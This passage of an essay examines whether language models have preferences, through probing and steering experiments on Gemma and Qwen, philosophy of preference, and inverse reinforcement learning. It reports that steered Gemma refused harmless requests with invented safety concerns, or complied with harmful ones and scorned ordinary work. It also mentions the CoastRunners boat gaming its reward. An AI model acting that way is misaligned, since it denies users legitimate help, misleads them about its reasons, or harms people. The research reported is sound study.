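The researchers first had each model choose between pairs of tasks, and used the choices to estimate a utility for each task, as Mazeika and colleagues had done with outcomes. The tasks included requests from real users, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They then showed the model one task at a time, recorded its activations at the end of the prompt, and trained a probe to predict the task's utility from those activations. On tasks the probe had not been trained on, its predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87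 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

The probe gives each task one number regardless of the alternative, so its scores can't form a cycle within one context. The model's choices still can, if something besides that number influences them. An earlier report on the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, gives an idea of how much the number leaves out. Gemma's probe matched the model's choice in 77% of pairs, and even the fitted utilities matched it in only about 87%.

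To test how well the wording of a task alone predicts a model's preferences, Gilg and colleagues trained a second probe on a text encoder, a network that turns text into numbers representing its meaning. This probe did worse than the one trained on either model's own activations, and the gap grew when they tested on a topic left out of the training.

The choice of encoder mattered a good deal. The earlier report used a very small one, whose predictions on unfamiliar topics correlated with the utilities at only 0.35, compared with 0.82 for Gemma's activations. A commenter called the comparison unfair and suggested a much larger encoder, which did almost as well as the activations of Gemma's base model. Much, but not all, of the information that predicts a model's choices is therefore available in any network that represents the meaning of the text.

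### A mathematics problem about cheese

A probe that recognises only the content of a task should give that task the same score however the model's tastes change. In one test, Gilg and colleagues changed those tastes by replacing one sentence of a ten-sentence biography in the prompt, so that the character loved or hated some subject. They compared the probe's scores for fifty tasks under the two versions. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen, the score for the task about that subject changed most.

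The researchers also told the model that it loved mathematics and found cheese tedious, or the reverse, and gave it mathematics problems about cheese. The prompts didn't specify which taste should take priority. Changes in the probe's score still correlated with changes in the model's choices, at 0.88.

One test gave the models an "evil" persona called Damien Kross, whose prompt says that constructive tasks disgust him. For the default assistant, harmful requests score lower than harmless ones. Under the evil persona, this order fully reversed only in Gemma, and only in readings taken at the end of a reply rather than at the end of the user's message. The text encoder's scores did not reproduce the reversal. In Qwen the gap shrank, but harmful requests still scored lower. Both models do meet the second condition for ordinary changes of taste, though.

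### Turning the score up

For the third condition, Gilg and colleagues showed Gemma two tasks and steered it by adding to the activations for the words of one task and subtracting from those for the other. Across the range of strengths they tried, the probability that Gemma chose a given task went from about 1% to about 99%. They extended the range after seeing some of the results, so the endpoints are exploratory, but the effect was nearly as large at lower strengths.

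The earlier report found a shift of only about 17 percentage points, even though it used pairs between which Gemma was already undecided. It took its direction from layer 31 of 62. Steering later proved to work best at layer 23 and hardly at all beyond layer 35, although probes can still read the score there. Presumably the network's choice is fixed by then, so the score no longer affects it.

Steering failed on Qwen. In a trial with ten pairs, it moved the choice by at most 6 percentage points at a strength that worked well on Gemma, and by at most 17 at much greater strengths. This was despite the probe predicting Qwen's utilities better than Gemma's. So Gemma meets all three conditions, but Qwen meets only the first two. A different method might still succeed, because Qwen sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, and Gilg and colleagues mention that steering tends to be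 weaker in such models.

### Taking the score away

If someone deleted the three numbers from the second fruit program, it could no longer choose. The equivalent edit to Gemma is to remove the direction, so that the activations for different tasks no longer differ along it. When Gilg and colleagues did this, Gemma made the same choice as before in 98% to 99% of pairs. Removing a random direction changed more choices, with 75% to 96% staying the same.

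This considerably weakens the result on steering. Steering along a direction can change a choice even if the model doesn't normally use that direction to choose. Gilg and colleagues think the choice probably draws on many other directions, so the network can work without this one. They also allow that removing any one direction out of more than five thousand may be too small a change to matter. They claim only that a direction with these properties exists, and their tests found others that also predict preferences.

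In *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between steering and removal. They had a small Qwen model move through a maze in which a wind would carry it to a tile worth plus or minus 15 points, and found a direction that separated good outcomes from bad. Steering along it changed 3.8% of the model's moves, while random directions changed at most 1%. Announcing the wind in advance changed about 41% of moves when the outcome would be bad and 24% when it would be good. Removing the direction barely changed the difference between the two announcements' effects.

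After the same model was trained with reinforcement learning in the maze, removing the direction at three layers reduced the difference between the announcements by 19%, compared with 2% before this training. A network may thus contain a usable score that it mostly doesn't use, and come to rely on it once training rewards doing so. Repeating the removal test on Gemma at several stages of its training could show whether the same is true of its choices between tasks, but nobody has done this yet.

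Gilg and colleagues have better evidence of where Gemma stores its decision. They gave it the same two tasks in both orders and copied the activations at the end of one prompt into the other, which changed the choice in 57% of cases. Gemma had produced the copied activations itself, so this test doesn't depend on pushing the network into a state it would never reach on its own.

But part of what they copied was only a task's position in the prompt. In a smaller set of prompts, the transplant changed the choice 84% of the time with the original tasks, and still did so 31% of the time when the second prompt contained two unrelated tasks. Those activations must have carried something like "take the second one", which records a decision without evaluating the tasks. This could also help explain how a model with a score for every task can still choose by position.

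### Liking or obeying?

If a probe's reading reverses with the persona, the model's preferences may have changed, or the model may only have registered what it is supposed to do. For example, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma to separate true from false answers to simple questions. They then told the model that it was opposite day and that it should answer accordingly. After a few exchanges, the probe scored false answers as true. They suspected that the probe had been tracking the answer the model was expected to give, which is normally the true one.

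The preference probe could have the same fault. Damien Kross, the evil persona, is supposed to choose the cruel task, so the scores of a probe that measured obedience to the prompt would also reverse when he appears. Gilg and colleagues answer this with their steering results. The persona chose whichever task they had steered upwards, including a helpful one that its prompt told it to despise. If the direction increased obedience to the persona, adding it anywhere should have pushed him towards the harmful task.

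They also applied the method to versions of Llama 3.1 8B that got their characters from extra training, so there was no persona prompt to obey. A probe trained on the ordinary assistant predicted the preferences of all eleven characters better than the assistant's own preferences did. The prompts about cheese and mathematics gave two conflicting instructions, so obedience alone could not determine the choice.

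These replies deal with obedience to a persona, but they don't answer a subtler version of the objection. A commenter on the earlier report suggested that the probe might detect that something is "likely to appear in the answer". Its author replied that the probe reads each task separately, before the model is given a choice. This rules out a comparison between the two tasks, but the probe might still distinguish a request the model is ready to carry out from one it would refuse, even when the prompt contains only one request. Steering could then work by making a task look like the next thing to do, without making it more attractive.

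The best evidence that steering changes more than a marker for "do this next" comes from requests with no alternatives. When Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma strongly downwards, it refused harmless requests and invented safety concerns to justify refusing. When they steered it strongly upwards, it complied with many more harmful requests but also turned down some ordinary work as beneath it. Changing only a "do this next" marker would be unlikely to make the model disdainful. These settings are extreme, though, and the researchers say they have not excluded every explanation based on instructions or on how much a task stands out.

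A direction can even track something like value without influencing what a model picks. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a signal in Qwen3 8B that an attempt is going well. They used conversations in which an assistant guesses a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and compared the activations before and after it satisfies the rule. Correct code scored higher along the resulting direction than code with errors. Steering downwards made the model abandon its approach to mathematics problems more often, and steering upwards made it persist.

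Jiang and colleagues then raised this score for one of the options in a user's message, but the model did not pick that option more often. The direction seems to track the model's confidence in what it is already doing. Gemma's preference direction does pass this test, which is a reason to take it more seriously as a preference. Jiang and colleagues' result is also a reason to be wary of any internal "value" that nobody has tested on choices.

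### Whose preference is it?

The probe's readings depend on the character the model is playing, so it is unclear who or what has the preference. The default character is also less fixed than it appears. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play up to 275 roles and compared the activations. The roles differed most in how closely they resembled the default Assistant, from evaluators and consultants at the near end to ghosts and bards at the far end.

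The models moved along this line during conversations. Requests for help with code kept them near the Assistant's end, while emotional conversations and questions about their own nature moved them away from it. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant. Preferences measured at the start of a conversation may therefore not hold fifty messages later, particularly if the conversation has turned to consciousness, as it did between the two copies of Claude.

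Gilg and colleagues compared the Assistant with six prompted personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and Damien Kross. They trained a probe on each persona and used it to predict the preferences of the others. For every pair, the probe predicted better than assuming that the second persona liked what the first did. The average correlation was about 0.44, which suggests that the personas share some of the mechanism behind their preferences, even though they favour different things. The direction found by the Assistant's probe also steered the choices of all six personas.

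It is uncertain how much of the representation different personas share. In an earlier abstract, Gilg and colleagues called it "largely shared across personas", but by October 2026 they said only that some information transfers. The more cautious wording fits the evidence better. When they trained Qwen to be a sadist, rather than prompting it to act as one, the Assistant's probe was almost useless for predicting the sadist's preferences, and vice versa.

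The network may have preferences of its own beneath all its personas. One version of this idea is that the Assistant lies beneath every other persona. If so, when a probe mispredicts a persona's preferences, its errors should lean towards the Assistant's preferences. Gilg and colleagues found that the errors leaned towards the preferences of the persona they had trained the probe on. Once they allowed for that, the errors resembled the Assistant's preferences no more than the mathematician's. This counts against a hidden Assistant, but the test couldn't detect a preference of the network's that resembles none of the seven personas' preferences.

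Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, compare several answers to the question of what in a language model could have a mind, if anything does. The network as a whole is a poor candidate, because it is helpful in one conversation and malicious in another, and no single set of preferences fits both. They think three others deserve to be taken seriously:

- the network as it runs in one conversation;
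- a persona, for as long as it lasts within that conversation;
- the mechanisms in the network that produce a given persona wherever it appears.

The case for attributing preferences to personas is that each has fairly coherent values, while a conversation can start with a helpful assistant and end with something quite different. The case for attributing them to the conversation is that an individual can remain the same through a change of personality. After an iron rod went through the head of Phineas Gage, a railway worker, people who knew him said he was "no longer Gage", but we normally think of him as one man whose personality changed. He kept his memories, and a new persona likewise has access to what the network stored earlier in the conversation.

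In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin showed that a model's persona can depend on this store as well as on the words in the transcript. They gave Qwen3 32B a conversation in which an assistant gradually comes to describe itself as conscious. They then edited the activations stored for the assistant's earlier replies, moving them towards the Assistant persona without changing the text. When asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten trials without the edit, and a language model in all ten trials with it.

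Preferences can depend on such states too. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) had models write short passages about two meaningless places, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". Each model then reread the passages, and while it read about one of the zones, they steered it in a direction associated with pleasant or unpleasant feelings. The text was the same in every condition, and they switched the steering off before asking where the model would like to continue. In five of the seven models, pleasant steering made the model more likely to choose that zone, and unpleasant steering made it less likely to.

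The network seems to have stored that the zone was a good place for anyone, rather than that it had liked being there. When the passages described visits by someone called Maya instead of the model, the effect on the model's own choice was about as large. The steering also changed the model's predictions about Sam, who had never been to either zone, at least as much as it changed the model's own preference.

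Damien Kross presents a similar puzzle. His prompt lists what he enjoys and what disgusts him, so his preferences come from a paragraph that anyone can rewrite, as did the goal of the agent that planned a Valentine's Day party. The default Assistant doesn't need such a paragraph, so it is a better candidate for having preferences that belong to the trained system. To find out where those came from, we have to look at the training.

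Some of what underlies a model's preferences is present before post-training. The earlier report found that the activations of Gemma's base model, which has no settled character, predicted the finished model's preferences on unfamiliar topics with a correlation of 0.63. The report suggests that the base model may already represent what the character it is writing would value, or that it may represent features of the tasks that happen to correlate with being liked.

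Berg and Kaiser could follow the next step in OLMo 2 32B because its developers have published versions from several stages of training. The direction for pleasant and unpleasant feelings was nearly the same in all of them, but in the base model it hardly affected the choice between zones. Most of the effect appeared during direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of replies to make the better one more likely.

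## What more than consistent choice might a preference require?

Two people could accept the results of every experiment on Gemma and still disagree about whether it prefers one task to another, because one thinks consistent choices are enough and the other thinks a preference also requires feeling. Philosophers have defended both positions and several in between. They also disagree about whether a system whose choices form a cycle can have preferences.

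### Nothing but the pattern

Behaviourists identify a preference with a pattern of choice. Observers can check such a pattern without direct access to the chooser's mind, and the definition applies to shoppers, crabs and computers alike. Guala (2019), in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, mentions an experiment in which hermit crabs that received electric shocks were more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one. He counts this as a genuine preference because the crabs' behaviour changes systematically with what they stand to gain or lose.

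But Guala is not a behaviourist, and he explains why with two diners who both go to Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent goes because he likes it better than Pizza Vesuvio. Tony likes Vesuvio better but believes it is closed. They make the same choice despite having opposite preferences, so an observer has to know what Tony believes to work out what he prefers. Beliefs are the kind of mental state that behaviourists hoped to do without. Nor can behaviourists easily infer Tony's beliefs from his behaviour, because they would first need to know his preferences.

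Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, replies that the observer needs to refer to mental states only to describe the options. Tony believed Vesuvio was not an option, so his choice is no evidence of how he compares the two restaurants. The preference itself can still be a pattern of choice.

This reply saves the definition but makes it harder to apply to language models. When a model picks the shorter of two lists of temperatures to convert, it may be treating the choice as one about how much work to do, or only as a question about lists. A tester has to establish which before counting the choice as evidence of a preference.

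On a behaviourist reading, an agent whose choices are cyclic can still have preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the simplest way to derive preferences from choices: A is at least as good as B if the agent ever chooses A from a set that also contains B. Preferences derived this way need not be transitive, so the rule program has cyclic preferences. The list program has none, because it ignores every offer.

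### Whatever predicts best

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, also starts from behaviour, but asks how we predict it. Often we treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expect it to act accordingly. He calls this the intentional stance. It works on people, most animals and chess computers, which will not take your knight if that would lose them a rook. It even works on a thermostat, which turns off the boiler when it "believes" the room is warm enough. Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour we can reliably and extensively predict in this way really has beliefs and desires.

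Dennett himself raises the objection that we could say the lectern in a lecture hall believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. We would then correctly predict that it stays put. He answers that we already knew it would, and chose the desire to fit, so the intentional stance gave us no new power to predict. The same answer applies to the list program, because we can already predict its choices from its list without attributing a desire to it.

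In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes a stricter test, on which talk of wanting must group together cases that no single mechanism explains. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. No single chemical explanation covers just those cases, but "it wants food" does. A simple thermostat fails the test because one mechanism explains every movement of its switch.

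Dennett partly answers this question with the example of a thermostat. If we connect the same device to a water tank, its "desire" for warmth becomes a desire for a certain water level, so there was little reason to say the desire was about warmth. As we give the thermostat more abilities, such as seeing people shiver, knowing some geography, and buying fuel from the cheapest dealer, it could do fewer other jobs without being rebuilt, and the case for saying that it wants this room to be warm gets stronger.

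Some critics object that this makes desires depend on the observer, since a clever enough physicist could predict a person's behaviour without mentioning desires. Dennett replies that such a physicist would miss something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different movements of the fingers and vocal cords, all with the same effect on the market. A physicist who predicts only the movements doesn't see what they have in common.

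Cycles make the stance less informative, but it still applies. Dennett says that when people deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs, there is no fact about exactly which beliefs and desires they have. The same is true of the rule program when someone offers it all three rooms at once, but we can still predict perfectly which it will choose from any two.

### How much inconsistency is too much?

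Donald Davidson's comparison of "prefers" with "longer than" gives a reason to think that cycles do matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that we "must strive to interpret" the phrase "longer than" as transitive, and he says the same of "preferred to".

This rests on the wider claim that we can attribute attitudes to people only if we assume that most of their choices make sense together. Suppose a guest takes tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea. We would first ask whether she misheard, or whether the juice was fresh the second time, and asking this requires that assumption. If none of her choices made sense together, we could not tell what she took the options to be, and any desire would fit her behaviour as well as any other.

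This argument allows for an occasional cycle, since it requires only rough consistency. It would count against a system whose choices were cyclic throughout. Even then, a cycle can be easy to understand. Guala describes a buyer who compares three cars on three features, here listed from best to worst:

- comfort: X, Y, Z
- speed: Z, X, Y
- price: Y, Z, X

To save effort, she takes whichever car wins on two of the three features. She therefore prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Yet we know what she wants, and a dealer who made Z more comfortable than Y could predict that she would switch from Y to Z. A hiring committee of three can produce the same cycle by majority vote if each member ranks the candidates as one of the features ranks the cars. No member's ranking is cyclic, so the committee's cycle comes from its voting rule.

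It seems more natural to say that she has badly organised preferences between the cars than that she has none. Davidson is right that she has none if preferences must behave like measurements of a single quantity, such as length, because her choices do not look like that.

### Worms and slime moulds

Simple organisms also break the rules of consistent choice. The biologists Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman found a non-cyclic example in a slime mould, a single large cell with no brain. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* explains that the slime mould's preference between foods changed when another option was added, as the language models' did when they chose between portfolios.

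*Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* (Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues, 2019) reports a real cycle in the choices of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. The researchers put 100 to 200 worms at a time in the middle of a dish and let them crawl towards either of two attractive substances. They tested 28 options, including different doses of seven substances, in all 378 pairs. The worms' choices were mostly orderly, and in more than 85% of pairs they preferred the option that attracted them more strongly on its own.

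But at certain doses, the worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. A group can cycle like this when its members have different rankings, as the committee did. To check for this, the researchers retested the few worms that had chosen trimethylthiazole over diacetyl, and this time they too preferred diacetyl. So the cycle did not come from a minority with stable preferences of its own, although the retest doesn't rule out that each worm's ranking varies from one test to the next.

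The cause seems to lie in the worms' sense of smell. With a moderate amount of diacetyl in the background, trimethylthiazole repelled them instead of attracting them. A background of trimethylthiazole had no such effect on diacetyl, and the researchers traced this asymmetry to particular sensory neurons. A substance's appeal could therefore depend on what else was in the dish.

An animal can make cyclic choices even when it is doing as well as possible by a single standard. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) shows that an animal that maximises its rate of food gain may choose intransitively, because the foods on offer now are a clue to what will be available soon.

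It would be odd to deny an AI system preferences solely because it sometimes chooses in a circle, while granting them to car buyers who do the same. But the worms do not support the case for AI preferences, since many people doubt that a worm prefers anything.

### A ranking that does some work

In a comedy by Molière, a doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. A behaviourist who says that someone took the apple because she prefers apples gives the same kind of empty explanation if "prefers" only means that she takes them. This is a good reason to want a preference to be something inside the chooser that helps cause the choice.

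The philosopher Daniel Hausman offers the most developed version. According to *What Preferences Really Are* (2022), he takes preferences in economics to be total subjective comparative evaluations. They are comparative because they rank one thing against another, and total because they take in everything the person considers relevant. Someone may enjoy cake more than salad and still prefer the salad for the sake of her health. These evaluations combine with beliefs to produce choices, so Hausman's view can account for Tony and the pizzeria he thinks is closed.

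One preference may have several causes. Guala imagines that Tony once felt sick after eating pepperoni pizza and has refused it three times since. The first time he followed a gut feeling, the second time he remembered the illness and decided against the pizza, and the third time he refused out of habit. We would say that he had the same preference throughout, although he weighed his options at most once. For Guala, a preference is a disposition that depends on beliefs and can have quite different causes in people, committees and robots.

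Functionalists can accept the example and still examine the internal states behind a choice. They identify a mental state by its role, whatever it is made of. The role of a preference is to evaluate options and motivate action, and Tony's gut feeling and his memory can both do this. His habit is a harder case, because it may motivate him without evaluating anything. On this view, a machine could have preferences. Mentalists who deny that machines have mental states would require more than a state that plays this role.

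Another objection is that there may be no evaluation before the choice. The philosopher Robert Nozick thought that reasons have no weights until we decide, and that deciding partly involves giving them weights. If so, the evaluation forms as we choose. This need not undermine Hausman's view, since a newly formed evaluation can still be a cause. But it does suggest that researchers should look for a language model's evaluation while it considers a task, as they did when they found and steered a preference direction in Gemma, rather than for a stored list of its favourites.

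A cycle rules out only one kind of inner ranking, a single fixed score for each option. The car buyer's three rankings by comfort, speed and price are all transitive, and all help cause her choices. A system could also compare each pair afresh and reach three results that form a cycle.

### Learning what pays

Other philosophers look at where the inner state came from. Timothy Schroeder holds that wanting something for its own sake is treating it as a reward, in the sense that representing it drives a certain kind of learning. On his account, desire normally causes pleasure and an urge to act, but does not consist in them.

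*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) uses learning to decide which AI systems are agents with goals. It begins with Fred Dretske's account of action. A bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. The bird pecks, finds the pellet tasty, and learns to peck whenever it is in that state. It learns this partly because the state correlates with red pellets, so Dretske counts its pecking as an action and not just a movement.

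Butlin thinks this is too easy to satisfy. AlexNet, a 2012 network that labels photographs, learned to answer "panda" when in a state correlated with pictures of pandas, yet it hardly seems to pursue anything. During training, it received the correct label after each picture, and its answers didn't affect which picture came next. By contrast, an agent trained by reinforcement learning has to learn that what it does now affects what it can get later.

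A robot that can reach room C only through room B shows how this works. It earns 10 points in C and nothing in B. For each action in each room it keeps an estimate, Q, of the points that will follow, and after each move it corrects the estimate by this error:

error = R + γ × Q(best action in the new room) − Q(action just taken)

R is the reward just received, and γ is the discount factor, here 0.9. Suppose every estimate starts at 0, the run ends in C, and the robot corrects an estimate by the full error each time.

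First run, A to B: 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0

First run, B to C: 10 + 0 − 0 = 10

Second run, A to B: 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9

The robot now gives a high value to entering B, where it has never earned a point, because B leads to C. Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour and argues that it separates agents from systems like AlexNet.

If an engineer wrote the numbers 9 and 10 into a new robot by hand, it would behave exactly like the trained one, so why should the history matter? Dennett raised this objection to Dretske, asking why evolution or design could not play the same role as learning. Butlin mentions that without the history requirement, thermostats would count as agents, and so would a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. He admits that a full defence needs more. His own requirement of instrumental behaviour would already exclude the thermostat, so it is not clear how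 much the history requirement adds.

Language models go through both kinds of training. Pre-training resembles AlexNet's training, because the network is given the correct next word and its guess does not change the text that follows. When developers then use reinforcement learning on whole replies, each word the model writes becomes part of its next input. A model can learn to check its working because checking leads to a rewarded answer, so the checking looks instrumental. By Butlin's standard such a model is probably an agent, though some of its apparent preferences may not come from reinforcement learning.

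These accounts allow for cyclic choices. A learner rewarded each time it enters a room will keep circling back forever, even though its values are consistent, as the boat in CoastRunners did with its targets.

### Does it have to feel like something?

Many people would say that a preference requires that something matter to the one who has it, and that nothing matters to a thing without feelings. On their view, a robot that never reaches C is not disappointed, however it learned its values, just as a thermostat is not disappointed if it never gets the room to 20 degrees.

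But people seem to keep their preferences when they feel nothing. Someone who prefers the sea to the mountains still prefers it in dreamless sleep. She may also prefer that a forest outlive her, although she will never feel pleased that it has. Defenders of the view that preferences require feeling can answer that she would feel something if she thought about the sea or the forest, and that this capacity is enough. On this amended view, a being must be able to feel in order to have preferences, but it doesn't need a feeling behind each one.

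Defenders also have to say which experiences count. *Which animals realize which types of subjective welfare*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares conscious unpleasantness to a conscious expression that something is bad. It notes that some people apparently have no inner speech or mental imagery. If a considered preference had to be a silent thought, these people would have none. The post finds it more plausible that thinking out loud or on paper also counts. A language model does plenty of thinking in writing, but that doesn't show whether it is conscious.

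In *Superficialism About Belief*, Schwitzgebel gives experience a smaller role. He argues that facts about belief depend entirely on actual and potential behaviour and conscious experience, not on any deeper structure. If we extend this view to preference, a robot that behaved just like someone who loves the sea, but felt nothing, would match only part of that person's pattern of behaviour and experience.

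Even without knowing whether a system is conscious, we can ask whether it has states with the structure needed for feeling good or bad. In the talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin suggests that such a state must pick out something present or imagined and motivate the system to pursue or avoid it. It should probably do this by influencing further thought rather than by triggering the action directly. The network that evaluates board positions in the Go program AlphaGo is a candidate, because its assessments of possible future positions affect which move the program makes. The values in the robot's table are closer to an urge to act, since they come at the end of the evaluation.

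Butlin also questions the idea that AI systems must enjoy their rewards. In the simplest kind of training, software uses the reward to adjust the network's weights after the network has produced its output. The reward doesn't affect how the network processed that input, so the network did not evaluate anything by receiving it.

A being with feelings can still have cyclic preferences. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man with a pain-causing device in his body that has settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up by one, never down, for $10,000. Each increase is too small to feel, so he always prefers the next setting and the money. Eventually he is in such agony that he would give back his whole fortune to return to 0. He plainly has preferences, even though they are cyclic.

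### An actor or a part

All these accounts assume we know which system we are asking about. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan and his colleagues argue that a chatbot is best understood as playing a role. When an actor playing Macbeth says he wants the crown, we don't conclude that the actor wants it. Shanahan and his colleagues illustrate the idea with the game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a language model may not have chosen one. If the user regenerates its final answer, the model may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers.

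A stated liking for poetry could be equally unsettled. The model might continue the conversation as a lover of poetry or as someone indifferent to it, depending on the choice of words at one point. Its choices could then form a cycle because a slightly different character answered each question.

One weakness of the comparison with an actor is that an actor has a life and wishes offstage, while it is unclear whether a language model has anything similar. Gilg and colleagues looked for preferences common to all of Gemma's personas and found no clear sign of them. A role is also harder to dismiss as pretence if nobody ever steps out of it. If a model plays an assistant who dislikes alphabetising lists and therefore picks other work, the lists stay unsorted. Defenders of the role-play view can agree, since a character's wants may have real effects without being the network's own. Their view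 then addresses whether the character or the network might have the preference, but leaves open what a preference is.

By contrast, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents, which are programs that store plans and goals as text, have beliefs and desires on several leading theories. Their reason is that the stored goals represent outcomes and help cause behaviour that we can predict from them. The program uses the stored text, and an agent with a different goal in its file behaves differently, which counts against the objection that the text means something only to people who read it.

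Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further, starting from ordinary descriptions rather than a theory of mind. We say, for example, that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions. Answering a question normally involves knowing something, knowing involves believing, and acting involves intending, so they conclude that such systems have the whole set of attitudes, including desires. Supporters of the role-play view would object that the system only plays someone who answers. Cappelen and Dever reply that a user who asks for a train time and gets the right one has received an actual answer. This reply is convincing about answers but less so about desires, because a timetable, which has no desires, can also supply the right time.

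### Four systems

The table applies the five accounts of preference to four systems. The chess engine is a traditional one, with a scoring formula that a programmer wrote.

| A preference requires... | Fixed loop | Chess engine | Reinforcement-learning agent | Current language model | Do cyclic choices rule it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a pattern of choice | no | yes | yes, if it responds to its options | yes, between many tasks | no |
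| success of the intentional stance | no | yes | usually | often | only if they leave little to predict |
| an inner ranking that causes choice | no | yes, if a stored score is enough | depends on its design | some evidence, mainly from Gemma | only a single fixed score |
| learning from reward | no | no | yes | probably, after reinforcement learning | no |
| feeling | no | no sign of any | no sign of any | unknown | no |

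Under every account, the robot that follows the fixed loop has no preferences, but not because its path is circular. It would also have none if its list sent it to room C and kept it there.

The proposed requirements give different answers for the chess engine, which ranks positions and acts on the ranking but learned nothing. If it had learned the same formula by playing against itself, the verdict in the fourth row would change, even though it would make exactly the same moves. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to give less weight to learning and more to what the system does with its scores.

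A robot that stores a table of learned values meets every requirement except feeling. Other reinforcement-learning agents store only a policy, with no separate estimate of what each action is worth, and someone would have to examine their internals to tell whether they meet the requirement in the third row.

Most of the uncertainty about the language model is factual. Removing the preference direction from Gemma hardly changed its choices, so researchers still don't know what normally produces them, but further experiments could settle that. Researchers also disagree about what would count as evidence that a language model feels anything, so no experiment so far can settle the last row.

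## What can be inferred about an AI system's objective from its behaviour?

Whichever theory of preference they hold, people often want to know an AI system's objective because it helps them predict what the system will do next. For example, an observer who thinks the boat in CoastRunners is after points will expect it to follow the targets if someone moves them. Developers can't test a system in every situation it will meet, so the natural approach, as Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) explain in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, is to infer the goals and beliefs it acts as if it had, and to expect it to act on them in untested situations too.

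Such a prediction can fail even if the observer has seen everything the system has done, because past behaviour usually fits many objectives.

### Which reward was it after?

Reinforcement learning produces behaviour from a reward function, and inverse reinforcement learning reverses this. It assumes observed behaviour is optimal and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They hoped solving it would help machines learn skills by watching experts, and might reveal what reward a natural system maximises.

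A major difficulty in inferring a reward function from behaviour is degeneracy, meaning that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere always fits, because it makes all behaviour optimal.

Take the robot that goes from A to B to C and back to A. A reward that depended only on the room would have to be the same in all three. If the reward can depend on moves, at least three reward functions fit:

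- zero for everything;
- one point for each arrival in a room;
- one point for each move in the order A, B, C, and nothing for any other move.

Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward that makes the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by as much as possible. This rules out a reward that is always zero. It also favours points for moving in the right order over points for arrivals, because a robot that earns points for arrivals could do just as well by going round the other way. But the touring program earns its points for arrivals. If someone locked the door from A to B, the program would reverse its route, but an observer using Ng and Russell's suggestion would wrongly expect it to shuttle between A and C, collecting a point on every second move.

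An experimenter can therefore learn more by changing the environment, for example by locking doors. If an agent always behaves optimally, an experimenter who could watch it in every possible environment could work out its reward function, except for differences that don't affect its behaviour, such as whether all the points are doubled. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, accept this but consider agents that might not be rational.

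### Competent or perverse?

They divide an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill and all its biases. An observer sees only the policy π, and so learns only that:

p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs that policy. So behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the result holds even if the observer knows the policy perfectly.

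Here are three pairs that produce the robot's loop:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| ignores the reward and always goes to the next room in the order A, B, C | 0 for everything |
| makes the move with the highest immediate reward | 1 for going to the next room in the order, 0 for anything else |
| makes the move with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for going to the next room in the order, 0 for anything else |

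The pair with no reward is a fair description of the list program. The pair with positive rewards describes a competent robot that likes going round, and the pair with negative rewards describes one that dislikes every move it makes but always makes it.

Every agent has a perverse twin of this kind. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. Then:

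(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

A twin of the touring program loses a point for each arrival and gains half a point for each cent it spends. It looks ten minutes ahead and picks the plan with the lowest score, so it makes exactly the same moves as the touring program.

The difference matters a great deal to someone who wants to help the robot or make it more competent, though not to someone who only wants to predict the next lap. If an engineer gave the perverse robot a planner that picked the highest reward, it would stop looping at once, because standing still carries no penalty. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a result about helpers who cannot rule out any reward function. Whatever such a helper does, under some reward function it will fall short of the best possible result by at least half as much as the worst possible helper could.

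### Why not take the simplest pair?

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists usually do, doesn't help to rule out the perverse robot, which few people would take seriously. They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Suppose the true pair of planner and reward takes a thousand lines of code. A few more lines can run the planner on the reward to produce the policy, and another few can build any pair in the table from that policy. So each of those pairs takes at most slightly more than a thousand lines, and may take far fewer. The pair that negates the true reward, and has the planner negate it again, needs only two more minus signs than the true pair.

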